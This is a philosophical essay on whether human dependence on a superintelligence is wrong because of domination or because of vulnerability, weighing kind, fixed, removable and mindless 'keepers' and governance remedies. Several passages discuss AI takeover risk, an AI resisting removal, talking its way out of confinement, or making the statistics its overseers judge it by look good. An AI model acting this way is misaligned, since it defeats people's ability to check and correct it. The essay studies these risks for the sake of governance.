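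Good parents try to make themselves less necessary. They let a child pour the milk and spill it, and later let her cross the road alone. According to BetaKit, Hinton showed a slide in Toronto saying that a maternal AI would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". That is better than only wanting to keep us fed. But parents don't usually think of their children's potential as limited compared with their own, and most hope their children will overtake them. An AI that regarded us as permanently limited might teach us to paint and play the piano but see no point in teaching us to run a power station.

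E. M. Forster imagined something similar in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, which Christian (2025) discusses in an essay on whether computers can care for us. People live alone in small apartments, and a Machine supplies everything they need. When the main character, Vashti, feels cold or cannot think of a word, she looks in a book that tells her which button to press. People therefore never learn to manage without the Machine, and they cannot survive when it breaks down.

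This difference is most damaging to the care account, because keeping capable people helpless is bad care by that account's own standards. Republicans are less interested in the carer's aims than in whether she has to carry them out. A parent may intend to hand over the house keys one day without being obliged to. An AI that cared for people as good parents do would teach them to produce their own food and medicine, and then let them do it. If it succeeded, their total dependence would end, and so would the republican complaint about it.

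The AI might refuse to let people live independently because it thought they would come to harm on their own, perhaps from less friendly machines. Parents of a severely disabled child sometimes have to make that judgement, and they can be right. But people already grow food, treat the sick and govern themselves, though often badly, so an AI that claimed they could never do these things safely would need very good evidence.

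## Does vulnerability or domination better explain the wrong of total dependence?

A republican and a follower of Goodin would both object to total dependence on a cruel superintelligence. It is harder to tell whether their objections differ, because domination looks very much like a kind of vulnerability.

### Are the accounts rivals?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of domination into four types, and it describes all of them in terms of vulnerability. The theories differ about what dominated people are vulnerable to.

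| | Society need not approve of the power | Society must treat the power as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The definition makes no moral judgement | Interference with choices, or coercion | Power with social approval |
| The definition relies on a moral judgement | Moral wrongs | Power with social approval that denies people's moral status |

On Pettit's theory, domination doesn't require social approval, so a gangster who collects protection money dominates the shopkeeper who pays it. Most theories that do require social approval don't count this as domination, because the gangster makes threats without claiming a right to obedience. A father whom custom entitles to command his household does claim that right. An AI that people obeyed only because it controlled their food would resemble the gangster. If later generations came to believe that it was entitled to rule them, it would resemble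 the father, and more theories would count it as a dominator just when people had stopped objecting.

Republicans use the language of vulnerability too. Pettit writes that people under a despot will complain mainly of being vulnerable to the despot's power. In *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, Humphries (2021) argues that more people should embrace "the republican idea of non-vulnerability".

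Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency also come close to Pettit's definition. Goodin requires the supplier to have discretion over what the weaker party needs, and a supplier whom others could check would have little discretion. But rules can remove discretion without giving the weaker party any control. In Lovett's example, independent judges enforce a ruling group's written privileges. The group has to follow the rules, but the people beneath it have no say in them. Pettit would object to that arrangement even if it did not meet Goodin's condition. Pettit also does not require the weaker party to need anything. The police dominate a rich man if they can arrest him whenever they like, even though he needs nothing from them.

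Domination is therefore best seen as one kind of relational vulnerability, in which an agent has power over someone who cannot check it. The two accounts disagree about what makes this bad. If the danger of harm makes it bad, people should mind it less as harm becomes less likely. Pettit agrees that they will worry less, but he thinks they still have a separate complaint about the power itself.

Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, argues that vulnerability is an *extrinsic disposition*, a tendency that depends on a thing's surroundings as well as its make-up. A key, for instance, can open a certain door only until someone changes the lock. Similarly, people who depend on a kind AI they cannot switch off are more vulnerable than people who can switch theirs off, even though both groups have the same bodies and needs. If Armstrong is right, a check on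 the AI would reduce people's vulnerability and their domination together.

Philosophers have begun to connect vulnerability and domination, mostly through *relational equality*, the view that equality is about how people stand towards each other rather than how much each of them has. Floris and Porro (2023), introducing a workshop called *Vulnerability and Relational Equality*, said that philosophers had rarely if ever discussed how relational equality and vulnerability are connected. They cited a 2015 chapter by Marie Garrau and Cécile Laborde on relational equality, non-domination and vulnerability. Porro and Straehle (2026) later edited a book with the same title as the workshop. They ask how people can relate as equals when one is much more vulnerable than the other, and they report that their contributors disagree.

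Garrau combines a theory of vulnerability with republican politics. According to a review, La Vie des idées' *All Vulnerable*, she thinks that redistributing rights and goods is not enough and can stigmatise the groups it is meant to help. She wants a democracy that includes everyone and, drawing on the republican tradition, lets people contest decisions. The kind keeper could include everyone by listening to them all, but people could not really contest its decisions. Garrau's combination is attractive as politics, but it leaves open whether vulnerability or domination explains the wrong in cases where the two accounts lead to different conclusions.

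### The pit and the rope

One way to separate vulnerability from domination is to start with a case of vulnerability and then add an agent. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit, where occasional mudslides are worse for those lower down. We can fully describe the danger to a woman near the bottom without mentioning anyone else, and Vrousalis calls this *absolute* vulnerability. Now suppose a man higher up has a rope and could easily throw it to her. Whether the mud buries her now depends on whether he is willing to throw it, so she is *relationally* vulnerable to him.

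For Vrousalis, the woman is relationally vulnerable to the man if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and can't make him hand it over. He says this is close to Goodin's account, but unlike Goodin he thinks exploiters don't need discretion, since somebody could be forced to exploit another person. An AI might likewise exploit people because its design left it no alternative.

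The man did not dig the pit, but his rope makes the misfortune depend on his will. Vrousalis thinks many misfortunes are already like this. Ramps and lifts greatly reduce the disadvantage of being unable to walk, so part of that disadvantage depends on what other people decide to build. A superintelligence would make far more misfortunes depend on its will. If it could cure every cancer and predict every earthquake, it would have allowed every death from either. People would become more vulnerable to it as it became more capable, even if they were in less danger than before.

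Goodin's principle easily covers the rope case, because it applies to harm that people fail to prevent. Pettit's definition fits less well, because a man who keeps his rope in his bag has not removed, replaced or misrepresented any option the woman had before. Pettit could reply that total dependence involves more than a refusal to help. An AI that controlled the land and the power stations could also stop people from feeding themselves, which would be interference.

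*How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019) uses the pit to ask what makes exploitation wrong. In its version, the pit is in a desert, and a passer-by offers to pull the woman out if she works for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life. A second passer-by offers $1 a day. She accepts the first offer, which leaves her better off than she would have been in the pit, but the man who made it is plainly exploiting her.

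The philosopher Allen Wood holds that people exploit others when they treat others' vulnerabilities as opportunities to advance their own interests. Richard Arneson objects that a surgeon who charges reasonable fees may make a good living from cancer patients who have nobody else to turn to. She benefits from their vulnerability without exploiting them. Richard Miller makes the same point about personal trainers, who would have no work if their clients were fit.

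Vrousalis concludes that exploitation is domination for self-enrichment. He focuses on the weaker party's reason for acting. When things go well, a patient takes medicine because it will cure her and a student reads a book because it is worth reading, not because the doctor or teacher has power over them. But a rambler who hands money to a highwayman does so because of the gun. A dominator gets people to treat his power as their reason for doing what he wants.

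This may not clear the surgeon. Her patients pay partly because she might not operate if they refused, and Vrousalis says only that his test for domination is "not clearly satisfied" and that we would need to know more about the background. He could say that the patients have good reason to pay a fair price whatever power she has, but then fairness would explain some of what he uses domination to explain. He is still right about Wood, because if it is sometimes fine to benefit from another person's weakness, the weakness alone cannot explain why exploitation is wrong.

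Wood also argues that servants can exploit their masters without dominating them. Vrousalis answers that power depends on the occasion. Goliath was usually the stronger, but David had the advantage when they fought. Early in a handover, the only person able to repair a failing data centre might have power over an AI for an afternoon. She could exploit the AI that day even if she lived under its control for the rest of her life.

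### An AI that wants nothing from us

Exploiters have to gain something, and a superintelligence might want nothing that people could supply. Vrousalis compares two slaves with the same owner. One produces more than she needs to live on, and the owner takes the surplus. The other produces just enough to stay alive, so the owner gets nothing from her. Vrousalis says the owner exploits only the first, though the second is still a slave. Similarly, an AI that had no use for the people who depended totally on it would not exploit them, but it could still dominate them.

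Vrousalis means something different by domination than Pettit does. He thinks "any parent or lover knows" that mere power over someone is not enough for domination. The stronger party must take advantage of that power in a way that shows disrespect. On his account, a keeper that made people exercise every morning by threatening to cut their wine ration would dominate them, because they would be running for the sake of the wine. He could say this even if the exercise was good for them. A kind keeper that supplied wine and medicine and left people to act on their own reasons would be more like a good doctor.

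Vrousalis therefore gives us reason to prefer domination to vulnerability as an explanation of exploitation. But he does not support the claim that unused power is objectionable, which republicans need in order to condemn the kind keeper.

### Verdicts on the four cases

Pettit, Goodin and Fineman did not write about these imaginary keepers, so the verdicts below are inferences from their theories. Fineman's view is the hardest to apply because she treats vulnerability as a continuum that includes everyone (Emory Law's *Vulnerability Theory and The Trinity Lectures*, 2025), so being vulnerable is not in itself grounds for complaint. Her verdicts have to be inferred from what she says about institutions.

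| Case | Domination (Pettit) | Duty to protect the vulnerable (Goodin) | Universal vulnerability (Fineman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind keeper | Objectionable, because only its goodwill restrains it | Unsafe, though it does its duty | Objectionable, because no democratic state makes its rules |
| Fixed keeper | Objectionable if it can overrule people, and otherwise not | Little to object to, unless it misjudges people's interests | Objectionable for the same reason as the kind keeper |
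| Mindless system | No domination, because there is no agent | Very dangerous, and the fault of people who could have prevented it | A bad institution, because people have nothing to fall back on |
| Removable keeper | Acceptable if everyone shares in the control | Acceptable if people watch it carefully | Acceptable if it answers to a democratic state |

Domination better explains what is wrong with depending on the kind keeper, while vulnerability better explains what is wrong with depending on the mindless system. Both accounts have difficulty with the fixed keeper.

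The case of the kind keeper tests whether power alone gives people a complaint, but the keeper is also more dangerous than it may seem. If it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of turning on people and killing all eight billion of them, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives a year. Goodin's followers would have good reason to object to that risk, even though the keeper would almost certainly kill nobody in any given year.

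Suppose the keeper became so safe that the chance fell below one in eight billion. The average loss would then be less than one life a year, and someone who cared only about harm would have almost no objection left. But people's relationship with the keeper would not have changed. If it decided to flood a valley for a reservoir, the families there could plead with it and might well change its mind, but they could not force it to stop. They seem to have a complaint about that even if the reservoir is a good idea and the keeper builds them better houses elsewhere.

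A follower of Goodin could again answer that the families are vulnerable to losing a say in their own future, but would then be relying on the republican complaint.

Unused power seems harmless in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Columbus sails around the edges of the Americas without landing and Europeans never use their power to destroy the societies there. It would be odd to call this a history of European domination. But the example is persuasive partly because the ships sail past and leave people to run their own affairs, whereas the kind keeper stays forever and supplies every meal. Roberts, in *Whose Realism*, includes persistence in the definition of domination, which distinguishes it from the short-lived vulnerability of a hostage or a robbery victim.

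So power alone can give people a complaint, though it would be misleading to say that the kind keeper wrongs them, since it may be doing the best it can with power it never sought. But people have reason to give up much more to end that power if the keeper is also dangerous. Vrousalis similarly separates whether someone has a complaint from how urgent it is. In his example, one billionaire blackmails another into mowing his lawn for a year. The victim needs nothing, so his complaint cannot be about need, but Vrousalis thinks the exploitation of poor factory workers is far more urgent.

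### When harm is impossible

The builders' definition of harm determines what the fixed keeper could do to people. If it included the loss of self-government, the keeper would have to give people control of food and energy, and total dependence would end. If it did not, Pettit's objection to paternalism would apply.

Theorists who define domination as the ability to wrong someone with impunity might conclude that the fixed keeper dominates no one, since it can never want to wrong anybody. But they would have to decide whether overruling a competent adult is a wrong. If it is, a keeper whose builders forgot to rule it out could still wrong people.

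The hardest case is a keeper that does not dominate people under Pettit's own theory and cannot want to harm them or interfere with their choices. On Goodin's account, people would have little to fear from it except breakdowns. But they might still have a complaint. Suppose the builders decided how much energy the keeper would use now and how much it would save for later generations. A century later, everyone alive might think the builders had chosen badly, and nobody would be able to change the decision.

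Bales's word *disenfranchisement* is a better description of this wrong than domination or danger, because humanity has lost its influence over decisions that shape its future. The builders do not dominate anyone, since they are dead and can no longer interfere. Danger is not the main problem either, since their choice might turn out to be perfectly safe. Fineman comes closest to explaining the complaint, because she wants democratic institutions to make the rules on which people depend. But she does not defend that preference, so her theory identifies the complaint without fully explaining it.

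Somebody chose the keeper's rules and could have left room for later generations to change them. Some people would not mind living under the keeper, and might compare it to the climate, which they also didn't choose and have adapted to, but nobody decided what the climate would be.

### When nobody is in charge

Total dependence on the mindless system would be wrong even though nobody was dominating anyone, because the system could starve everyone. Goodin's principle explains this wrong: people let everyone become dependent on something that could fail them, when they could have kept farms and power stations under human control. Once that choice had become irreversible, those living with the system would be in terrible danger and nobody could rescue them, like the people in the pit before anyone had a rope.

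Some theorists of domination would resist this verdict because they think that systems, and not only agents, can dominate people. The encyclopedia describes workers managed by algorithms, which set workloads and cut the pay of anyone who falls short, or fire them. The workers usually cannot contest these decisions. The encyclopedia also describes "labor republicans", who criticised industrial capitalism because a few people owned the land and tools. In their view, even a worker without a boss was unfree, because he had to find one to live.

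Pettit and Lovett would reply that people dominate others *through* systems. This seems right about the algorithms, because a company owns them and could change them. It also fits the workers without land, since owners benefit from their position. But it doesn't fit the mindless system, which has no owner and whose power profits nobody. Philosophers who blame social structures usually mean ones that rank some people below others, such as slavery or patriarchy, and a system that treated everyone alike would not do that. It may be less confusing to call the mindless system a man-made hazard.

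Real systems might not be so mindless. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes agents that work out a plan for whatever situation they meet, such as a local council, from agents that have ready plans for a limited number of situations, such as a team of lifeguards who know what to do when a swimmer gets cramp or drifts towards rocks. He now allows that both kinds can dominate. He is writing about groups of people, but a network that detected shortages and moved food to where people needed it would also have ready plans. It might therefore count as an agent on his account, though it could dominate only if it knew about its power.

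### When people keep control

The removable keeper has the opposite problem, because people control it but are not safe. They might switch it off in a panic and cause a famine, or keep it running after they should have stopped it. The fixed keeper might look after them much better. If only harm mattered, people should prefer the fixed keeper whenever it would save more lives. Republicans would often prefer the removable one even if it saved fewer lives.

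Republicans have a good case when the difference in outcomes is small. Most adults would not accept a guardian who made every important decision for them, even if the guardian could add a month to their lives. But it would be strange to insist on human control over the AI for the sake of freedom if that control was likely to end in a famine that killed billions. Republicans don't have to insist on it, because they can hold that domination is a serious evil without claiming it is the only one.

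It also matters which people can remove the keeper. Pettit says lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A committee with sole control of the switch would dominate everyone else in the same way. It could demand almost anything by threatening to turn off the food supply, or to leave a dangerous machine running. Most people would then have several human masters instead of a superhuman one. Goodin's principle leads to the same worry, because everybody would be vulnerable to the committee's decisions.

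Giving everyone a vote would help, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most individual citizens do not meaningfully control their state. One vote among billions would give a person very little control over a superintelligence. Republicans therefore have to settle for shared control and protection for minorities, and the removable keeper passes their test only if people have both.

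A standoff with the AI would not end its domination of humans. Andreas Schmidt describes two equally matched gunslingers in a place without law. Either could kill the other by drawing first, so he says that each dominates the other. Humans and an AI that could destroy each other would be in much the same position. The humans could hurt the AI, but it would still have unchecked power over them.

### Could the wrong be inferiority?

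Minsky's remark about pets suggests another explanation. A pet is in its owner's power, but it also ranks below its owner, and people may object to the ranking more than to the power. Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, thinks we each have a claim against being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. He calls being ranked this way *subordination*, and thinks it explains our objections to slavery and caste better than domination does.

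Being in somebody's power is one way to be subordinate. A person nobody could interfere with might still be subordinate because they have less influence than others over what third parties do, or because others get more respect and courtesy for no good reason.

Subordination also requires the people involved to notice it. In Pettit's summary, this can happen when the stronger party uses its power or welcomes having it, or when the weaker party submits. Pettit infers that the stronger party could end subordination, but not domination, by refusing to use or endorse its power. The kind keeper might therefore try to end people's subordination by treating them as equals. But submission can take the form of gratitude that the stronger party has not used its power, so people who thanked the keeper for its restraint would be helping to keep themselves subordinate.

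Kolodny thinks inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, confined to one part of life, or easy to escape, or when the people involved also relate as equals at some deeper level. For example, a player who takes orders from a coach on Saturday can vote against him at a residents' meeting on Monday. Total dependence has almost none of these features, because it never ends, it covers everything people need, and they cannot leave. A kind AI might sincerely regard people as its equals, but nothing else would temper its power.

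All this would be a strong case against the kind keeper if Kolodny's theory applied to it, but he limits subordination to relations between "individual, natural persons". He says it would be a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. An AI is not a natural person, so on his theory it cannot subordinate anyone.

Kolodny's restriction makes more sense for states than for a superintelligence. People don't expect to be a government's equal, but an AI with a name, a voice and opinions of its own might seem much more like another person. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority partly to the pecking orders of social animals, and people might react to such an AI in the same way. He could reply that a person who feels inferior to a machine is mistaken. Anyone extending his theory to AI would have to show that people really rank below it, not just that they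 feel inferior.

Pettit agrees that the theories are about different things, but he denies that republicans have misunderstood what people dislike about masters. He argues that words such as "master" and "despot" refer to someone who has power over others. The master will usually rank higher as well, but that is because people know about his power. Pettit concludes that non-domination and non-subordination are separate ideals, each with its attractions.

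One advantage of Pettit's ideal is that it covers agents of any kind, including states and companies, so it can also apply to a superintelligence. Schmidt's gunslinger example also supports treating power as a complaint separate from inferiority, because neither gunslinger is inferior to the other and both have something to fear. Callum Zavos MacRae, however, thinks that the gunslingers are not dominated at all, and that the complaint against slave owners and tyrants was always about unequal status. If he is right, republicans who object to the kind keeper should explain how it makes people inferior, and Kolodny doubts that a machine can do so.

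Kolodny could still object to the kind keeper, because he accepts that being subject to "alien power" may be objectionable, though he thinks inferiority is the clearer wrong. His theory also helps in judging how people would treat each other under such a machine. If the keeper took advice from a few hundred people whose judgement it trusted, everyone else would soon take care to be polite to them, even if they never gave an order. On Kolodny's theory, these advisers might count as other people's superiors even though the keeper would not.

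## What would each account have us do?

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so people can still decide whether to build one and how much to let it control. If one came to control everything they needed, they would have few decisions left to make, so both accounts are most useful before total dependence begins. The accounts differ on whether good enough protection could make such dependence acceptable.

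### Should anyone build a superintelligence?

Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt the research. He writes that most people who fear superintelligence try to work out how to make it friendly, when one might expect them to want a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. Many of them seem to assume that somebody will invent anything that can be invented, and a few think the benefits justify the risks.

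Sparrow admits that he cannot judge how likely superintelligence is. His argument counts only against research on AI that people could not check. A program that reads X-rays has no power over anybody's choices, and a keeper that people could remove would pass the republican test if everyone shared in controlling it. But nobody knows in advance which research would lead to a machine that people could not remove.

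A ban would create some power too, since its enforcers would have to inspect large data centres all over the world. Republicans would want courts and elected bodies to oversee the inspectors. But people have long experience of restraining police forces and none of restraining a superintelligence, so the inspectors' power is a poor reason for republicans to oppose a ban.

Under the vulnerability account, making someone dependent can be permissible. A couple who decide to have a baby create a completely dependent person, and they do nothing wrong if they look after it. Surgery is a closer comparison to dependence on a superintelligence, because the patient could look after herself before the anaesthetic. We accept her helplessness because she agreed to it, she needs the operation, it will be over in a few hours, and other people in the room would stop the surgeon if he attacked her. Total dependence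 on a superintelligence would be permanent, nobody could intervene, and many people would not have agreed to it, including everyone born later.

Goodin's principle could still permit total dependence, but only if the protection were extremely good, because the builders could not correct a mistake afterwards. Paul Christiano, who was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers are nowhere near this. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If he is even roughly right, a follower of Goodin should oppose building a superintelligence now as firmly as Sparrow does. They would disagree about what to do only if safety research succeeded.

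The vulnerability account also gives a reason to build a superintelligence. People with an untreatable cancer are vulnerable to other people's decisions about whether to look for a cure. If a superintelligence would find one ten years sooner, those who delay it owe an explanation to the patients who die in the meantime. This argument doesn't justify total dependence, since an AI could discover a drug without controlling the food supply. But Goodin's followers have to weigh these patients against everyone the superintelligence would endanger. Sparrow mentions such benefits mainly to say that they would need to be spectacular to be worth our freedom.

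People who called for slower AI development in 2026 mostly based their case on danger. Christiano fears a takeover, and Willison (2026) reports that the AI company employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about competitive pressure and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, also appealed to individual agency and freedom, which brings it closer to Sparrow's view.

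### Checking something much cleverer than we are

If somebody did build a superintelligence, republicans would want people to be able to check, contest and remove it, as they can with powerful officials. When a central bank or a police force has too much power, the usual remedy is to narrow its mandate, strengthen its overseers or replace the people in charge.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026) argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the gap in capability is itself the source of domination. Reformers can redesign a bad institution, but a new committee would not make the AI less capable or its members clever enough to oversee the AI.

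Adding more committees might not help either. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint somebody else next time, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. These checks all depend on people being able to judge how well the bank is doing. If overseers could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning, the checks would fail together, because they would learn little from its explanations, would not know what to ask, and could not tell when to punish it. The AI might also foresee which statistics they would use to judge it and make those look good.

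People's power to remove the AI is just as hard to guarantee. An AI might let people switch it off because it wanted to respect their wishes, but then they would be relying on its goodwill. Its design might make resistance impossible however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the kind of AI that worries republicans. *Cognitive Comparability* compares an AI that accepts removal to the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took emergency powers in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to resign, who could have ruined his reputation if he had not, and who were about as clever as he was.

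One might object that the paper's result is built in. If legitimate rulers must give reasons that citizens can understand, a ruler that nobody can understand is bound to fail that standard. The paper replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, with central banks, for instance, doing fairly well on accountability. This shows that the standards do not condemn everything, but not that they are the right ones for a superintelligence. The paper's better reply is that the failure may reveal a limit in the theory. It also mentions a possible substitute for contestation, a constraint strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference whatever the AI's abilities. Imposing such a constraint would mean building something like the fixed keeper.

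But the argument moves rather quickly from intelligence to power. A brilliant physicist can be locked in a prison cell, and people can switch off the removable keeper even though it is as intelligent as the other keepers. What a superintelligence could do to people would also depend on what they had let it control. Republicans can therefore try to limit its control over farms, power stations and weapons, though this might not be enough, since the physicist could talk a guard into unlocking the cell and a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive.

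Another possible approach is to limit the gap in capability between superintelligence and people while people can still decide how large it grows. OpenAI's November essay proposes such limits. They could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, could slip beyond human control. This is close to Sparrow's view that friendliness is not enough.

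OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. This may not track whether people could still stop the system, which is what republicans care about. They would also ask who sets the limits and who can raise them. If the companies could raise them at will, everyone else would be relying on the companies' self-restraint. OpenAI wants common standards across the industry, but republicans would want a law that the companies could not change.

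Slowing development gives people time to prepare checks, but the gap could still grow without limit. For example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the day OpenAI's essay appeared, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

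### Making the dependency harder to exploit

The vulnerability account starts from what people need, so it would have us secure food, energy and medicine, keep other suppliers in business, and make sure people have the reserves and skills to cope when something fails. Like Hinton, it would also call for an AI that reliably cares about people.

A dependency is exploitable only if all four of Goodin's conditions hold, so a measure that removes any one of them would make the dependency unexploitable. Each condition suggests a remedy for AI, though Goodin did not design any himself.

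| Goodin's condition | A measure that would break it | How the measure could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship is one-sided | Make the AI need something from people, such as electricity from power stations that only they can run | The AI builds its own power stations or wins over the operators |
| People need what the AI supplies | Use the AI only for things people could do without | People reorganise their lives around it until they can no longer do without it |
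| Only the AI can supply it | Keep farms and clinics under human control, or buy from several independent AIs | The cheapest supplier drives out the rest, or the AIs act together |
| The AI has discretion over the supply | Give everyone a fixed entitlement, delivered by machinery the AI cannot alter | Nobody is able to keep the AI away from the machinery |

Keeping other suppliers is probably the most practical of these, because they can be worse than the AI as long as they keep people alive until something better is available. Suppose a country could get by on 60% of the food it now uses, by wasting less and eating less meat. Its own farmers grow 20%, AI-run farms grow the other 80%, and the farmers would need a year to expand to 60%. The country could survive losing the AI if it stored 40% of the food it now uses in a year. That would be expensive, and voters might resent paying for it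 after thirty years without an AI failure.

The fixed entitlement would work like a state pension, except that courts can enforce a pension. Under total dependence, an entitlement would need some protection that the AI could not remove.

A caring AI does not appear in the table because it removes none of the four conditions. Kindness would make the AI less likely to exploit our dependence, but no less able to. A follower of Goodin should therefore treat Hinton's proposal as an addition to the other measures, or as a fallback if they all fail.

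Removing one condition would not make people safe either. A water company can't cut off a village that has its own well, but somebody could still bomb the village. An AI that people did not need could still attack them or take their land, so republicans would want a check on it even if human farmers grew all the food.

### Can people gain leverage over an AI that needs nothing?

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out a general theory of how weaker parties gain power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Like Pettit, he thinks this power exists even when A is not using it. His basic rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and the same holds in the other direction:

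power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence grows with how much B wants the things A controls, and shrinks as it becomes easier to get them elsewhere. Someone who needs a loan to build a house depends heavily on a bank if no other bank will lend to them, and much less if several others would. Emerson does not say exactly how the two factors combine, because he thinks researchers would have to find that out by observation.

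Emerson illustrates the theory with two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. We can call the child with the new friend Ann and the other one Ben. Ann now has somebody else to play with and Ben does not, so she slowly starts to get her own way. Emerson lists four changes that would make the relationship more equal:

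1. *Withdrawal*: Ben loses interest in playing.
2. *Alternatives*: Ben finds other friends.
3. *Status*: Ben gives Ann admiration, or something else she values, so that she wants his company more.
4. *Coalition*: Ben and the new child act together, so that Ann cannot turn to one when the other refuses.

Withdrawal and alternatives make Ben less dependent on Ann, while status and coalition make Ann more dependent on Ben. If a superintelligence wanted nothing that people could provide, only withdrawal and alternatives could work. Giving it status through praise would have no effect. A coalition would also fail, because a strike hurts an employer who needs the work done, but the AI would lose nothing even if everyone on Earth stopped working.

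Withdrawal could only partly reduce people's dependence, because they might give up films and holidays that the AI provided but would still need food. The remaining option is to turn to other suppliers. Totally dependent people have none and could create them only if the AI let them, so people would have to build them up before becoming totally dependent.

Emerson's equations also imply that if the AI does not depend on people at all, the relationship is equal only when people do not depend on the AI at all. Getting half their food elsewhere would reduce the AI's power over them, but they would still have no power over it. Even growing all their food would not make the relationship equal, because Emerson understands dependence broadly enough to cover most kinds of power. If people want to stay alive and the AI could kill them, they depend on it for their safety.

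People would have some leverage over a kind AI, because it would want them to live well and they could make that harder. They could, for example, go on hunger strike until it gave them control of a power station. But this would work only as long as the AI cared about them, and even a kind AI might decide to feed the strikers by force.

Coalitions are more promising before anyone builds a superintelligence, because AI companies still need engineers, customers, electricity and government permission. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer. Emerson thinks that in all legitimate authority, a group both backs and limits the person in charge. Voters and employees could limit AI companies in the same way, but only while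 the companies needed them.

### A safe keeper or a removable one?

The two accounts give conflicting advice when the keeper that people cannot remove is the safer one. Suppose people have to choose between two keepers. The first is kind, nobody can ever remove it, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 0.1%. People can remove the second, but they often manage it badly, so the yearly chance is 2%.

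If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. This is about 9.5% for the unremovable keeper (1 − 0.999^100) and about 87% for the removable keeper (1 − 0.98^100).

Goodin's principle favours the unremovable keeper, because everyone's life is at stake and that keeper is far more likely to keep them alive. Pettit's theory favours the removable one, because people who chose the other would be living under a master. But republicans need not treat domination as the only evil, so a republican appalled by the 87% could choose the unremovable keeper and still say that it dominated people.

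Goodin's followers need not treat the figures as final either, since the figures rest partly on the assumption that people never learn. People who could correct or replace their keeper might get better at managing it. If the yearly chance of catastrophe started at 2% and fell by a tenth each year, the chance over a century would be about 18%. People could not make the unremovable keeper safer in this way, whatever they learned about it. If its yearly risk stayed at 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years would be 63%.

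It is also hard to see how anyone could know that the unremovable keeper's risk was only 0.1% a year. The estimate would probably come from its builders, who might be wrong, and nobody could act on the error if it were discovered. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the real risk is 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century rises from 9.5% to about 19%.

| | Unremovable keeper | Removable keeper |
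|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe each year | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance over a century, as stated | 9.5% | 87% |
| Chance over a century, adjusted | 19%, if the estimate might be wrong | 18%, if people learn |

With both adjustments, the two keepers are about equally dangerous, so a follower of Goodin would have little reason to prefer either and could choose between them on republican grounds. With only one adjustment, the unremovable keeper is still safer. People who want to keep control for the sake of safety therefore need good evidence that they would learn, and it isn't enough to point out that the builders might be wrong.

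The size of the catastrophe matters too. The unremovable keeper would kill an average of 8 million people a year, or 0.1% of eight billion. The removable keeper's average would be lower, even with a catastrophe every fifty years, if each were a famine that killed fewer than 400 million people. Such famines would still be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild and might manage the next keeper better.

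### When protection makes people weaker

The better a keeper looks after people, the less practice they get at looking after themselves, which is one way help can produce pathogenic vulnerability. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes how this could happen under an AI that acts in everyone's best interests. Once the AI makes better decisions than people do, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results, so people let it choose their jobs, their partners and even their votes. They gradually become worse at making decisions, thinking critically and caring for each other, and institutions come to prefer the AI's judgement to theirs.

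Krook compares this to a *conservatorship*, in which a guardian makes decisions for a person who cannot manage their own affairs. Normally the person's inability is the reason for appointing a guardian, but here the guardian would help cause the inability. If an AI said people could not cope without it, that might be an exaggeration in the first year but true after fifty years.

Krook's assumption that no reward could make up for losing autonomy seems too strong, since people often give up some of it for good reasons, as patients do when they follow a doctor's orders. People can also lose many skills, such as shoeing horses, without harm. The skills that matter most here are those people would need to survive without the AI, or to notice that it was treating them badly.

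People might not mind losing even these. Emerson calls it *cost reduction* when the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less, and he suggests this may explain the "painless" loss of freedom among people of low caste. Cost reduction is easy to confuse with withdrawal. People who stop wanting the AI's luxuries have withdrawn and depend on it less, while those who stop wanting a say in how it runs things no longer mind their dependence but are just as dependent as before.

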